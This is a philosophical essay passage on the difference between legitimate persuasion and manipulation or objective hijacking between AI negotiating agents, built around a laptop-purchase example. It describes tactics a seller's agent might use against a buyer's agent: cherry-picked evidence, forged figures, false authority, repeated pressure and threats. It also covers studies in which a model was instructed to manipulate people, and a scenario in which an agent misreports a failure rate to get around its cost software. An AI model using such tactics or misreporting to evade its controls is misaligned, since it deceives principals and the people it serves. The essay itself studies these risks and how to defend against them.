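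Conversations also change from one kind to another. Two agents deliberating about how to hang a picture may start to negotiate over who fetches the hammer, which helps them hang it. But when pay talks between a union and managers turn into a quarrel, the quarrel can wreck the talks. Žagar (2018), in *Between Fallacies and More Fallacies?*, tests such shifts by asking whether the new conversation helps or blocks the goals of the original one, and whether the parties agreed to the change.

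This explains why selective evidence seems worse in some settings than in others. The research agents that Smith and colleagues tested had the same principal, so they were engaged in something like an inquiry. An agent that shared only the results supporting its own hypothesis would be breaking the rules of that inquiry, even if every result was true. A seller's agent that shared only favorable facts while haggling would be doing what everyone expects.

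Agents often start talking without settling what kind of conversation they are having, and an agent may have no authority to change it. Message 6 is a request for the buyer's agent to aim at the best deal for both sides, which would in effect turn a negotiation into a deliberation. Walton notes that deliberation can require people to sacrifice their own interests, and that the best plan for a group may not be the best for any of its members. Even if the two agents agreed to the change openly, the buyer's principal would still pay £40 more for each laptop. Agreement between the agents is therefore not enough when the new rules would make a principal give up something it never offered.

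### Google DeepMind's definitions and tests

In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned the philosophers' distinction into working definitions for AI output. They define both rational persuasion and manipulation as output likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the user's decision-making or their control over it.

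El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm, which is the damage that manipulation does to someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is whatever goes wrong afterwards. If an AI system used good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person went on to develop an eating disorder, that would be an outcome harm without a process harm. They count arguing in technical language that the listener can't follow as closer to manipulation, however sound the argument is.

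Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, built tests on these definitions and ran them on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards a particular view. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

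The tests measure how often the model uses any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, pressure to conform and false urgency. They also measure how often people change their minds or act on their new views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. Another language model counted the cues in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

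On public policy, both versions of the model generally moved people more than the cards did. The version told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other, but the difference in their effects on people's views was not statistically significant. The instruction to manipulate made more difference in the investment studies, where it further strengthened views that people already leaned towards, and in the health studies, where it led more people to switch sides.

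These results support the view's emphasis on how influence works, because on public policy, counting changed minds would miss most of the difference between the two versions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their second measure "persuasive efficacy", since it includes changes of mind produced by honest persuasion. However, their measure of process is a list of tactics chosen with human psychology in mind, and it would not detect a model that misled people by presenting evidence selectively.

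All of this work is about people. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains that Google DeepMind now tracks whether its models become capable enough for someone to misuse them to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could cause severe harm. King plans to study next how the ability to act as an agent affects manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) also describes manipulation as shaping another person's beliefs, emotions or decisions. None of these definitions specifies what manipulating a language model would mean.

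### When the target is a language model

Most of the philosophical accounts rely on features of the human mind, such as conscious awareness or fatigue. Gorin's account of rational capacities is easier to apply to AI agents because he describes the capacities only by what they do. They allow someone to revise beliefs logically, judge options by their own beliefs and values, adjust to new information and act on the result. A buyer's agent can succeed or fail at each of these whether or not it is conscious.

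For a language model, it makes more sense to ask whether a message worked through its meaning or its form than whether it literally "bypassed" the model's reason. A model processes all text alike and has no separate faculty of reason to bypass. For the same reason, a counterpart can't easily send it a subliminal message. But form can still matter, and Laddha and colleagues found that the position of an instruction often decided whether a model followed it. People have similar weaknesses. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment, so he tells her that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive. The wording decides her answer, even though both statements give her the same fact.

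This kind of fault is easier to test for in a model than in a person, who would remember the first attempt. A researcher can restore the agent to its state before the message arrived, send the same facts in different words or in a different order, and compare its decisions over many runs. If the agent usually buys B after one version and A after the other, the form of the message made the difference. This test doesn't detect lies or nagging, which work just as well when reworded. To detect nagging, the researcher would have to remove the repetitions, keep the facts, and see whether the agent still bought B.

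The concept of hidden influence also needs some adjustment for AI agents, because the buyer's agent receives all of the seller's messages but its principal may never read any of them. A useful question, adapted from Breakey, is whether the tactic would still work if the principal were reading along. A verifiable test would still work, but a false claim to speak for the principal would not.

The view applies whether or not a model can feel guilty. If a seller's agent writes that a refusal would hurt it deeply, and the buyer's agent orders B as a result, the appeal has changed a decision that should have depended on cost. This could plausibly happen because, as El-Sayed and colleagues note, training on human feedback can make models sycophantic, so that they adjust their answers to suit the other party regardless of the facts. A counterpart could exploit that habit much as Irving exploits Tonya's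 guilt. But an emotional message can be relevant. If the seller reports that the buyer's staff are miserable because their laptops keep crashing, the buyer's agent has learned something about what its principal might want.

The concept of fatigue is harder to apply to AI agents. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance until the person forms intentions that don't reflect their considered values. A model doesn't tire during a conversation, but after fifty messages from the seller, the principal's instructions may be a very small part of the text it is reading. How much this affects current models is an empirical question.

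Giving in is also harder to defend for an agent than for a person. A parent who finally buys the phone gets some peace, and the patient who takes the drug keeps the doctor's goodwill. A purchasing agent gains nothing when the messages stop. Unless delay or a soured relationship would harm its principal, repetition gives the agent no reason to change its order, and giving in is a mistake.

Another question is whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. It could easily settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with a designer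 who took too little care. A seller's agent trained to maximise sales raises the same problem. The answer matters for deciding whom to blame, but the buyer's agent has gone wrong in the same way whichever answer we choose. Google DeepMind's definitions avoid the problem because they refer to an output's likely effects rather than anyone's intent.

It is also unclear whom such manipulation wrongs. Many philosophers think it wrongs the target, by undermining their autonomy or treating them as a thing, but few people would worry about the autonomy of a purchasing agent. The encyclopedia discusses a man who wants a hospital bed and convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. A principal is in much the same position as the psychiatrist when someone misleads its agent into ordering the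 wrong laptops. The agent's decision binds the principal, even though nobody has interfered with the principal's own reasoning.

Sophie Gibert's theory of manipulation fits this situation better than most. She argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, which here could be the principal's right not to have others subvert its agent. If so, whether the influence was legitimate depends on both how it worked and what the principal is entitled to expect from its agent and from those who deal with the agent.

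### Messages 2 and 4

In message 2 the seller's agent has ten reports on A and sends the three worst. On the trickery account this is manipulation, because it presents three unusual reports as typical. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways AI systems can persuade people harmfully. The case isn't quite rational manipulation in Breakey's sense, because the seller's agent isn't sincere. It knows that the ten reports together make A the better buy. If the other seven reports came from laptops that had spent most of the year in a cupboard, and the seller's agent honestly thought they would give the wrong impression, it would be in Anna's position. Whether the message was manipulative would then depend on what the buyer's agent had reason to expect.

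If the seller's agent has said that it represents the seller, the buyer's agent should expect a one-sided case, and both Breakey and Walton would treat the selection as a normal part of the exchange. If the seller's agent has presented itself as a neutral adviser, the same three reports are manipulative. This distinction improves on the permissive view, which gave no grounds for criticizing the seller in either case. A platform could also apply it by requiring agents to say whom they represent.

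The case is harder if the seller's agent is open about its role but selects its evidence because it knows that buyers' agents never ask how many reports exist. On Renzo's account this is manipulation, because the seller's agent deliberately exploits how the buyer's agent reasons to make it reason badly. The usual exemption for salespeople suggests that it is legitimate, but the exemption seems much weaker here. Breakey justifies it on the ground that listeners who know they are getting one side can look for the other, and this seller's agent knows that its listener won't. A drawback of this conclusion is that the legitimacy of the message now depends on what the sender knew about the reader, which nobody can tell from the message.

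Message 4 combines repeated pressure with a claim to authority, and it is easier to explain on this view. Neither gives the buyer's agent any information about the laptops. The hidden-influence account has trouble explaining what is wrong with the pressure, as it does with nagging, because the pressure is not hidden, but the other accounts can explain it. Some insistence is normal in a negotiation. A seller's agent may say twenty times that it won't go below £660, and the buyer's agent learns something from this if it is true, but saying twenty times that B is the better laptop adds nothing to saying it once.

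The claim to authority is worse, because no kind of dialogue allows one side to decide the matter for the other. If the claim is false, it is deception. But a principal might have told a supplier to choose the model, and then the agent would be right to order B, though only after checking with its principal. Even then, a counterpart that repeats the claim to discourage the agent from checking is working against the agent's reasoning.

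## The view that beliefs may change but ends may not

On the third view, a counterpart may change an agent's beliefs, and thereby its actions, but not its ends. This fits how people delegate. A principal who sends an agent to buy laptops expects it to learn about laptops, often from sellers, but not to change its mind about what the purchase is for. The view may also give us a simpler test than any theory of manipulation, because we only have to find out whether the message changed the agent's beliefs or its ends.

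### Castelfranchi's two filters

Computer scientists were designing software agents with explicit beliefs and goals long before language models. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, asked what such an agent needs to stay autonomous among others that want to influence it. Autonomy in this sense is relational, so an agent can be autonomous from one party but not from another. Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy, the freedom to choose how to carry out a task, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. A buyer's agent needs only executive autonomy from the buyer, but it needs both kinds from the seller.

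Castelfranchi's solution is a "double filter" between incoming influence and the agent's behaviour. The seller's agent might try to exert such influence by writing that the buyer should order B because A often fails.

1. The belief filter determines what the agent accepts as true. The agent considers whether the claim is relevant and credible. It also relies on its knowledge of its own mind, so a stranger can't simply tell it what it thinks or wants. It will at least conclude that the seller wants it to order B, and it may or may not conclude that A often fails.
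2. The goal filter determines whether the agent takes on the seller's goal. It does this only if the seller's goal would serve a goal that the agent already has, which Castelfranchi calls self-interested goal adoption. If A still looks cheaper, ordering B serves none of the agent's goals, and it declines.

Other agents can therefore influence its goals only indirectly, by changing the beliefs those goals depend on. Promises and threats cannot change what someone believes, a principle Castelfranchi calls the "Pascal law". If the seller offered £100 to any agent that believed A was unreliable, the agent would have a reason to say it believed this, but no evidence that it was true.

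The term "self-interested" doesn't quite fit an agent that works for somebody else. In a commentary for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), Castelfranchi describes autonomy while acting on behalf of a user as a special issue for artificial agents. The natural adjustment is to put the principal's goals into the goal filter. A buyer's agent would then adopt a counterpart's goal only when doing so helped the buyer.

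### How beliefs support goals

An agent that chooses its goals in the light of its beliefs gives a counterpart many points at which to influence it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, set out to list them. They start from the principle that an agent cannot activate, keep, prefer or pursue a goal without beliefs that support it. A goal then goes through four stages on its way from a desire to an action, and different beliefs matter at each. Applied to the goal of buying model A, their scheme looks like this:

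| Stage | Beliefs that matter | A seller's claim that could change them |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Whether something has happened that calls for the goal | The office's old laptops will get security updates for three more years |
| Evaluation | Whether the goal is already met, will come about by itself or is impossible | A is out of stock everywhere |
| Deliberation | What the goal costs, what it conflicts with, how valuable and how urgent it is | A fails 25% of the time |
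| Checking | Whether the agent has the ability, the opportunity and a suitable means | A's maker doesn't accept the office's method of payment |

Any of these claims could stop the agent from buying A while it still wanted low costs, and on the third view persuasion ought to work this way. As Castelfranchi (2011) says in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, the value of a means derives from the value of its ends. Evidence that A is a poor way to save money takes away the agent's reason to want A.

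The deliberation stage is a problem for the third view because it includes beliefs about how valuable a goal is. If an agent's ends also rest on such beliefs, a counterpart could change the ends by changing the beliefs, and the third view would permit what it was meant to rule out. Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave open whether their model should use preferences here instead of beliefs about value.

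### Probabilities and utilities

Decision theory gives the view a more exact form. After receiving a message m, the agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a | m) = Σ P(s | m) × U(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. P(s | m) represents the agent's beliefs, meaning how likely it thinks each state is after reading the message m. U(s, a) represents its ends, meaning how good the result of action a would be in that state. A message changes the agent's choice legitimately if the shift in P explains the new choice with U held fixed.

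In the laptop example, the state is whether the machine fails, and U is minus the price, minus another £400 if the machine fails. To apply the criterion, we give the agent its new beliefs and its old U, and check whether it still buys B.

Message 1 was the verifiable test. If the seller tested 100 laptops, it raises the estimate of A's failure rate to 22.5%. Message 6 was the request to aim at the best deal for both sides. Suppose the seller earns £100 on each B and nothing on A. An agent that accepts the request subtracts that £100 from the cost of B.

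| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | £640 | £680 | A |
| Message 1: new beliefs, old U | £690 | £680 | B |
| Message 6: old beliefs, new U | £640 | £580 | B |
| Message 6 with the old U restored | £640 | £680 | A |

Message 1 passes and message 6 fails, as they should under this view. The seller's agent could still turn message 6 into a legitimate offer. Selling a B is worth £100 to the seller and costs the buyer £40 more than A, so they have £60 to share. If the seller cut its price from £660 to £590, B would cost the buyer £610 in total, £30 less than A, and the seller would still earn £30. The buyer's agent could then order B without changing its U.

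Castelfranchi's 2011 slides explain the difference between the request and the offer. In an exchange, each side takes on the other's goal only to get something in return, like Adam Smith's butcher and baker. In strict cooperation, the two sides depend on each other for the same goal, so anyone who cheats defeats their own purpose. Message 6 is an invitation to the buyer's agent to treat an exchange as if it were cooperation and give up its side's claim to a share of the gains.

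Sometimes a message changes both an agent's beliefs and its ends, and neither change alone would alter its choice. Suppose the seller tested only 20 laptops, which raises the estimate to 17.5% and the cost of A to £670. Suppose the agent also begins to value repairability at £15 a machine, which lowers the cost of B to £665. The agent orders B, but it would have bought A if either its beliefs or its U had stayed the same. The criterion counts this order as illegitimate because the new beliefs alone don't explain it, even though the evidence accounts for most of the change in relative cost.

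It can also miss a change of ends that makes no difference yet. If the seller sent the large test together with message 6, and the agent accepted both, the test alone would justify ordering B. A month later the agent might pay £50 too much for a monitor because the seller earns £60 on it. A principal who wants to catch this has to check whether U has changed, even if the first order was good.

### Lies and threats

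Message 5, the false failure rate, passes the test easily. The agent orders B because it believes the lie. Its U is unchanged, but the principal loses £40 on every machine. The belief filter might stop an implausible or unproven figure, but a well-made forgery would get through.

The view also allows threats. Suppose the seller will cancel the office's support contract unless the office buys B, and this would cost the office £100 for each laptop. Buying A now costs £740 in all. The threat has changed the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it buys A, and with U held fixed it should order B. The Pascal law doesn't rule this out, because the seller really will cancel the contract and so hasn't tried to frighten the agent into believing something false.

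A defender can reply that neither case is objective hijacking. The agent in message 5 is still trying to save its principal money, so the seller has defrauded the principal without changing the agent's objective. This usage is reasonable, and it may help to decide what went wrong and who should repair it. But a principal who has paid £40 too much for every laptop will not care much about the distinction, and a platform that banned only changes of ends would let the seller continue. A fixed U is therefore not sufficient for legitimate persuasion. The view also needs a standard for beliefs from one of its rivals, such as a rule that the evidence be true and fairly chosen, and a separate rule about threats.

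### An agent that is unsure what its principal wants

Message 3 causes the opposite problem. The seller's agent argues that the buyer's principal would care about repairability, which the principal never mentioned. If the agent treats the cost formula as the whole of its mandate, it can act on this argument only by adding a new term to U, and the criterion condemns the change. But many agents have reason to think that their instructions are incomplete, and Anthropic asks Claude to consider standards that the user never states. For an agent like this, what the principal wants is one more fact about the world that it doesn't know for certain:

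EU(a | m) = Σ P(s, w | m) × U(s, w, a)

Here w stands for what the principal wants, and the sum now runs over every combination of s and w. Suppose B is easy to repair and A isn't, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its principal would pay £100 more for a laptop that is easy to repair. Repairability then takes an expected £20 off the cost of B, bringing it to £660, so the agent still buys A at £640. It should switch once the chance exceeds 40%. If the seller's argument raises the chance to 50%, B comes to £630 and the agent orders it. Its U hasn't changed, because U already included a value for repairability in case the principal wanted it.

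So the same message, with the same result, changes the ends of one agent and the beliefs of another. This threatens the whole view, since a seller can present almost any new end as a discovery about the principal. The seller could support message 6, for instance, by arguing that the buyer's principal would want to treat its suppliers fairly.

The definition of goal adoption in Castelfranchi's slides suggests one way to limit the damage. An agent adopts someone's goal when it takes on that goal because it believes the other person has it, and it keeps the goal only as long as it believes this. We can test for that dependence by having the principal say that it doesn't care about repairability. An agent that has only changed its belief should then go straight back to A, while one that keeps looking for repairable laptops has acquired a new end.

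The seller's claim about repairability is also unsupported, and the seller could make it even if it were false, so it shouldn't move the agent from 20% to 50%. The agent should give more weight to something it can check, such as the fact that the office employs its own repair technician.

The agent can also ask the principal whether it cares about repairability. If there is a 50% chance that it does, ordering B without asking has an expected cost of £630. If the agent asks first, it will buy B at an effective cost of £580 when the principal cares and A at £640 when it doesn't, for an average of £610. Asking therefore saves an expected £20 a machine, or £2,000 on an order of 100. When a counterpart's argument is about what the principal wants, the principal can usually settle it for much less than that.

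### Lewis on desire and belief

If beliefs about what is good could fully replace desires, there would be no separate ends to protect. The philosopher David Lewis gave a well-known argument against one version of this idea, first in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) and then in a simpler form in *Desire as belief II* (1996). Lewis was defending the view, which goes back to David Hume, that desires move us to act and we use beliefs only to work out how to satisfy them.

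The opponent in Lewis's first paper describes a philosophy department that must hire either Neiss, your sensible and affable old friend, or the disagreeable Meane. You vote for Meane, who is a slightly better philosopher, because you believe it would be good for Meane to get the job. Your belief seems to have overcome your desire. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold, and that your cold desire to hire the best candidate moved you.

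The formal argument concerns the claim that a rational person desires X exactly as much as they believe that X would be good. Writing V(X) for the strength of the desire and G for the proposition that X would be good, this means V(X) = P(G). Lewis combines it with an assumption called invariance, on which merely learning that X is true shouldn't change how much you desire it. Together they imply that learning X never changes your confidence in G:

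P(G | X) = P(G)

Ordinary learning can break this equation. Let X be "the office is getting repairable laptops", and suppose that an agent gives X and G a 50% chance each and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4, and the equation holds. Now the agent learns only that X and G are not both false. Three combinations remain, each with a probability of 1/3. G is true in two of them, so P(G) is 2/3. X is also true in two, but G is true in only one of those, so P(G | X) is 1/2. The agent has updated correctly by Bayes' rule and can no longer satisfy both of Lewis's conditions. As Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*, anyone who insisted on desire as belief could not change their mind in the way the rule requires.

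Many philosophers now doubt that the argument shows as much as Lewis thought. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues against the invariance assumption. In the version of decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of X measures how welcome the news of X would be, and news you already know is worth nothing. So becoming certain of X generally changes its desirability. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that desire as belief and invariance are compatible if factual and evaluative beliefs are independent, so that learning a fact never affects your view of what is good. Where the two kinds of belief are connected, they find it unsurprising that learning X changes how much you value it.

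Hájek and Pettit point to another way out, which is to let what counts as good depend partly on the agent's state of mind. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defends a weaker claim, that we should desire things according to their expected goodness, which allows for degrees of goodness. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, disputes this too, proving that Broome's claim and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

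The third view doesn't depend on the outcome. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* notes that "good" in these arguments can mean that something satisfies a particular person's desires, and an agent can have beliefs about what satisfies its principal's. But those beliefs don't make it serve the principal. The seller's agent may know as well as the buyer's agent does that the buyer wants repairable laptops, and use the knowledge to charge more for them. The two agents could agree on every fact, including what the buyer wants, and still work for different people. So even an agent unsure of everything else in its mandate needs one end that isn't a belief, which is to do what its principal wants. On the most defensible version of the third view, this is the end that counterparts may not change.

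Bradley and List's condition also suggests a way to check the agent. Evidence about failure rates shouldn't normally affect its beliefs about what its principal wants, so if a test report leaves it more concerned about repairability, something has probably gone wrong. There are exceptions. News that the office employs a repair technician could properly change both the agent's estimate of what a failure costs and its view of what the office values.

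### Arguing about the interests underneath

Negotiators often change each other's aims without changing their ends, by arguing about why they want what they ask for. *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (Sycara, 1990) describes PERSUADER, a program that modelled how arguments change the beliefs and behaviour of the two sides in labour disputes. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1993) gives agents explicit beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, and treats argument as a repeated exchange in which each agent tries to change the other's intentions. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues later developed interest-based negotiation, a form of this in which agents discuss the goals behind their demands.

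Suppose the buyer's agent insists on delivery by Friday and the seller can't manage it. If the agents discuss only dates, the deal fails. If the seller's agent asks why Friday matters, it may learn that twelve new employees start on Monday and need computers. It can then offer to lend the office laptops for a week. The buyer's agent drops its demand for Friday delivery, which was only a subgoal, and still achieves its end of having the new employees equipped on Monday. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's terms, the seller's agent has corrected a belief about means and ends, namely that the staff could start work only if the order arrived on Friday.

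The third view allows all of this, and it would be a poor rule for commerce if it didn't. But a seller's agent can keep asking for the reason behind each goal. The buyer's agent wants low costs because its principal wants to save money, perhaps to pay better salaries. The seller's agent can then argue that better laptops would please the staff more than a pay rise. Each step looks like an argument about means, but by the end the buyer's agent is deciding how its principal should treat its employees. The principal needs to say how far along this chain of reasons its agent may go. If it has asked for the lowest total cost and given the agent no discretion, the agent should treat low cost as an end.

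### Whether a prompted model has a U

In the older software agents, a programmer could look up the goals in memory. A language model's prompt contains a sentence such as "minimise total cost", but that sentence only describes a U, and the model's behaviour may not fit the description. The requirement that U stay fixed therefore has to apply to the agent's effective objective, which is whatever its choices in fact aim at. If it applied only to the sentence, every message would pass, including message 6, because a counterpart can't normally edit the principal's instructions.

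One way to give this a meaning is to treat U as a summary of the model's choices. A researcher could offer the agent many pairs of unfamiliar laptops, state their prices and failure rates, and see how much more it will pay to cut the failure rate by ten percentage points. If the agent pays about £40, as the formula implies, however the researcher words the question, it is reasonable to say that it has this U. If it pays £25 after one wording and £90 after another, it has no single U that a counterpart could change, so the criterion can't be applied. The researcher could repeat the test after the seller's messages to see whether the amount has changed, although choices alone can't generally distinguish a change of ends from a change of belief.

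In a 2024 paper, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, acknowledge a gap between concepts such as goals and the way language models behave. They still propose a shared set of these concepts as a level of description that helps people understand, design and control agents, whatever the underlying technology. On this approach, a U is partly something for engineers to build.

A developer could do that for a purchasing agent by moving the cost formula out of the prompt and into ordinary software. The language model would read the seller's messages and report only an estimate of each laptop's failure rate, and the software would calculate the costs and place the order. Message 6 would then have no effect through the formula, which doesn't include the seller's profit. Message 3 would also fail, even if the seller was right about repairability, unless the model could pass the suggestion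 on to the principal. The seller could still mislead the model with a false failure rate as easily as before.

The model could also get around the formula by misreporting A's failure rate. If message 6 had persuaded it and the evidence indicated a rate of 17.5%, it could report 21%, and the software would order B. A change of ends would then look like a change of belief. The developer could make this harder by having the software also calculate the failure rate from the test results, so that the model decides only which results to trust.

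## The view that an agent may be argued into new ends

On the fourth view, a counterpart may change an agent's ends as well as its beliefs, as long as it does so by giving good reasons. Suppose the seller's agent argues that it is wrong to throw away repairable machines, and the buyer's agent comes to care about waste for its own sake, knowing that its principal doesn't. This is hijacking on the third view, which doesn't allow a counterpart to change an agent's ends, but on the fourth view it depends on how good the argument was. A bare request such as message 6 wouldn't qualify, since it gives the agent no reason to care about the seller's profits.

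The case for the view starts with people. Someone who gives up hunting after thinking hard about animal suffering has acquired a new end, and few of us would say that anyone hijacked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes one family of theories on which autonomous people can change their minds when they discover good reason to. John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty also applies. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should leave themselves room to find out that they are wrong again. An agent that can never revise its ends is stuck with any mistakes its principal or developer made in choosing them.

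### Daniel, Elsa and jazz

Not every change of ends is acceptable, so anyone who holds this view needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, proposed one for people. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that human values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Developers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones.

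Ammann treats legitimacy as a matter of procedure, as it is for political institutions. We can accept that an election was fair without approving of the winner. In Ammann's main example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. After weeks of listening closely, he comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members do the same.

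Daniel and Elsa end up with the same love of jazz, so the difference must lie in how they got there. Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts whenever he liked. Elsa may have chosen her first meeting with the cult, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose. A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz and the platform may encourage compulsive viewing.

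Ammann's readers raised several objections. One reader pointed out that people absorb new values whenever they join a new social group. At first they only pretend to hold the group's values, but insincere pretence is easy to spot, so they soon come to hold them. This seems mostly fine, though few people direct the process as Daniel did.

The same reader found problems with several simpler rules. A rule against changes caused by physical interference with the brain, such as from an iron bar or heroin, would also rule out antidepressants. A rule that required only consent would allow a drug that causes schizophrenia, if the patient agreed to take it without knowing the effect. Approval in advance isn't enough either. If each pill in a series came with $1 million, made you 1% more like a mass murderer and left you more willing to take the next, you could approve every step and still become someone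 you would have been horrified to become. A counterpart could do the same to an agent by asking for a series of small concessions, each acceptable by the standards the agent has just acquired.

Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Such a change fails Ammann's criterion, even if the person would approve of it both now and if they knew much more. Ammann accepts that the criterion will rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful, but thinks this is worthwhile to avoid much worse ones.

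A more basic objection is that people's real ends shouldn't change at all, and that what Ammann calls value change is only a change of means. One could say that Daniel always wanted musical pleasure and has found a new source of it. This objection is close to the third view, but the reader who raised it conceded that people have no fixed set of ultimate values and don't clearly distinguish those values from their others.

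A buyer's agent could meet Ammann's criterion quite well. If it heard the argument about waste, broke off the conversation, looked for its own evidence and considered the other side, its change of mind would resemble Daniel's. If the seller's agent controlled everything the buyer's agent read until it agreed, the change would be more like Elsa's.

### What theories of autonomy would ask of the agent

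Philosophers have looked for similar criteria to explain what makes a desire someone's own. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires about which desires to have. On his theory, people are free when the desire that moves them is the one they want to move them. Lecture notes from Pomona College contrast two people who lack this freedom. An unwilling addict is moved by a desire he doesn't want to be moved by, and a "wanton" has no preference about which desire moves him. An agent that took up whatever goal the latest message suggested would be much like a wanton.

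Frankfurt would ask whether the buyer's agent, after the conversation, wants its new concern about waste to guide it. We would learn little from the answer, because whatever led the agent to care about waste would probably also lead it to approve of caring. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the problem with a case adapted from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is a student with friends and hobbies. Her professor can't persuade her to spend all her time studying, so the professor has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip, but she passes Frankfurt's test because she weighs her reasons, approves of the new desire and stays at home.

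*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes critics' objection that manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as easily as their desires. Testing those judgements against still higher ones starts a regress. The problem is plain with a language model, because the seller's messages are still in the context window when someone asks the model what it wants to want.

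In John Christman's theory, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it arose. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes the original 1991 version, in which a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended. This lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection itself must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In a later version, autonomy depends on whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on the process that produced it. Elsa might well reject her love of jazz once she learned about the drugs.

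In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman acknowledged two difficulties. Accidental factors could affect how someone would react in a hypothetical situation, and people can hate a process while valuing its result. A pianist, for example, may love playing and still resent a crotchety old teacher's methods.

The test can actually be run on a language model. An operator could show the agent a full record of how it came to care about waste, perhaps including that the seller's agent had tried 40 arguments on other buyers before finding one that worked. Repeating the test many times could average out the accidents that worried Christman. The new end fails the test if the agent usually drops its concern about waste. If the agent keeps it, the argument may have been a good one, however the seller found it.

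But Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, doubts that this kind of test can deal with thorough brainwashing, because people's reactions to their history depend on the minds they have now. A good enough brainwasher would produce someone who approved of the brainwashing. The operator could avoid this problem by questioning a copy of the agent from before the conversation, but that copy would judge the new end by its old ends.

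Mele's cases of people changed overnight give a reason to think that an agent's history matters to responsibility. De Marco and Cyr (2024) quote two of his cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck enjoys killing people, after deliberately training himself out of his early misgivings about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds to her surprise that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Many people would hold Chuck responsible but not Sally, although the two now have similar values and similar abilities to reason about them. If they are right, the difference must lie in how Chuck and Sally acquired those values.

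Frankfurt disagreed, holding that the origin of the conditions that lead someone to act makes no difference to how freely they act. Nomy Arpaly, whom Cyr quotes, points out that ordinary people also go through conversions as uninvited and irrational as Beth's. The presence of a manipulator may not matter much either. In another version, a freak electromagnetic storm changes a woman named Natalie as the psychologists changed Sally, and she seems no more responsible than Sally. Similarly, a note corrupted by a software fault could mislead a buyer's agent as badly as one forged by a seller, though only the forgery could count as hijacking.

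Mele's test, as Weimer describes it, is roughly that a value isn't authentically yours if it arrived in a way that bypassed your capacities for controlling your mental life, such as your ability to assess and revise your values, and if this left you practically unable to get rid of it. Mele also argued that someone can develop a desire autonomously and later no longer govern themselves in having it. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. Later she rationally concludes that she should stop, but she can't.

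By this test, an argument in conversation is less worrying than a change to an agent's weights or stored notes. An agent that finds a bare preference in its notes is like Sally waking up with Chuck's values, whereas an argument at least gives it something to assess. Mele would also want to know whether the agent can give up its concern about waste. An operator could test this by presenting strong arguments against the concern. If none of them weakens it, the agent is in Alice's position, even if it first adopted the concern for good reasons.

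### Whose ends should judge the change?

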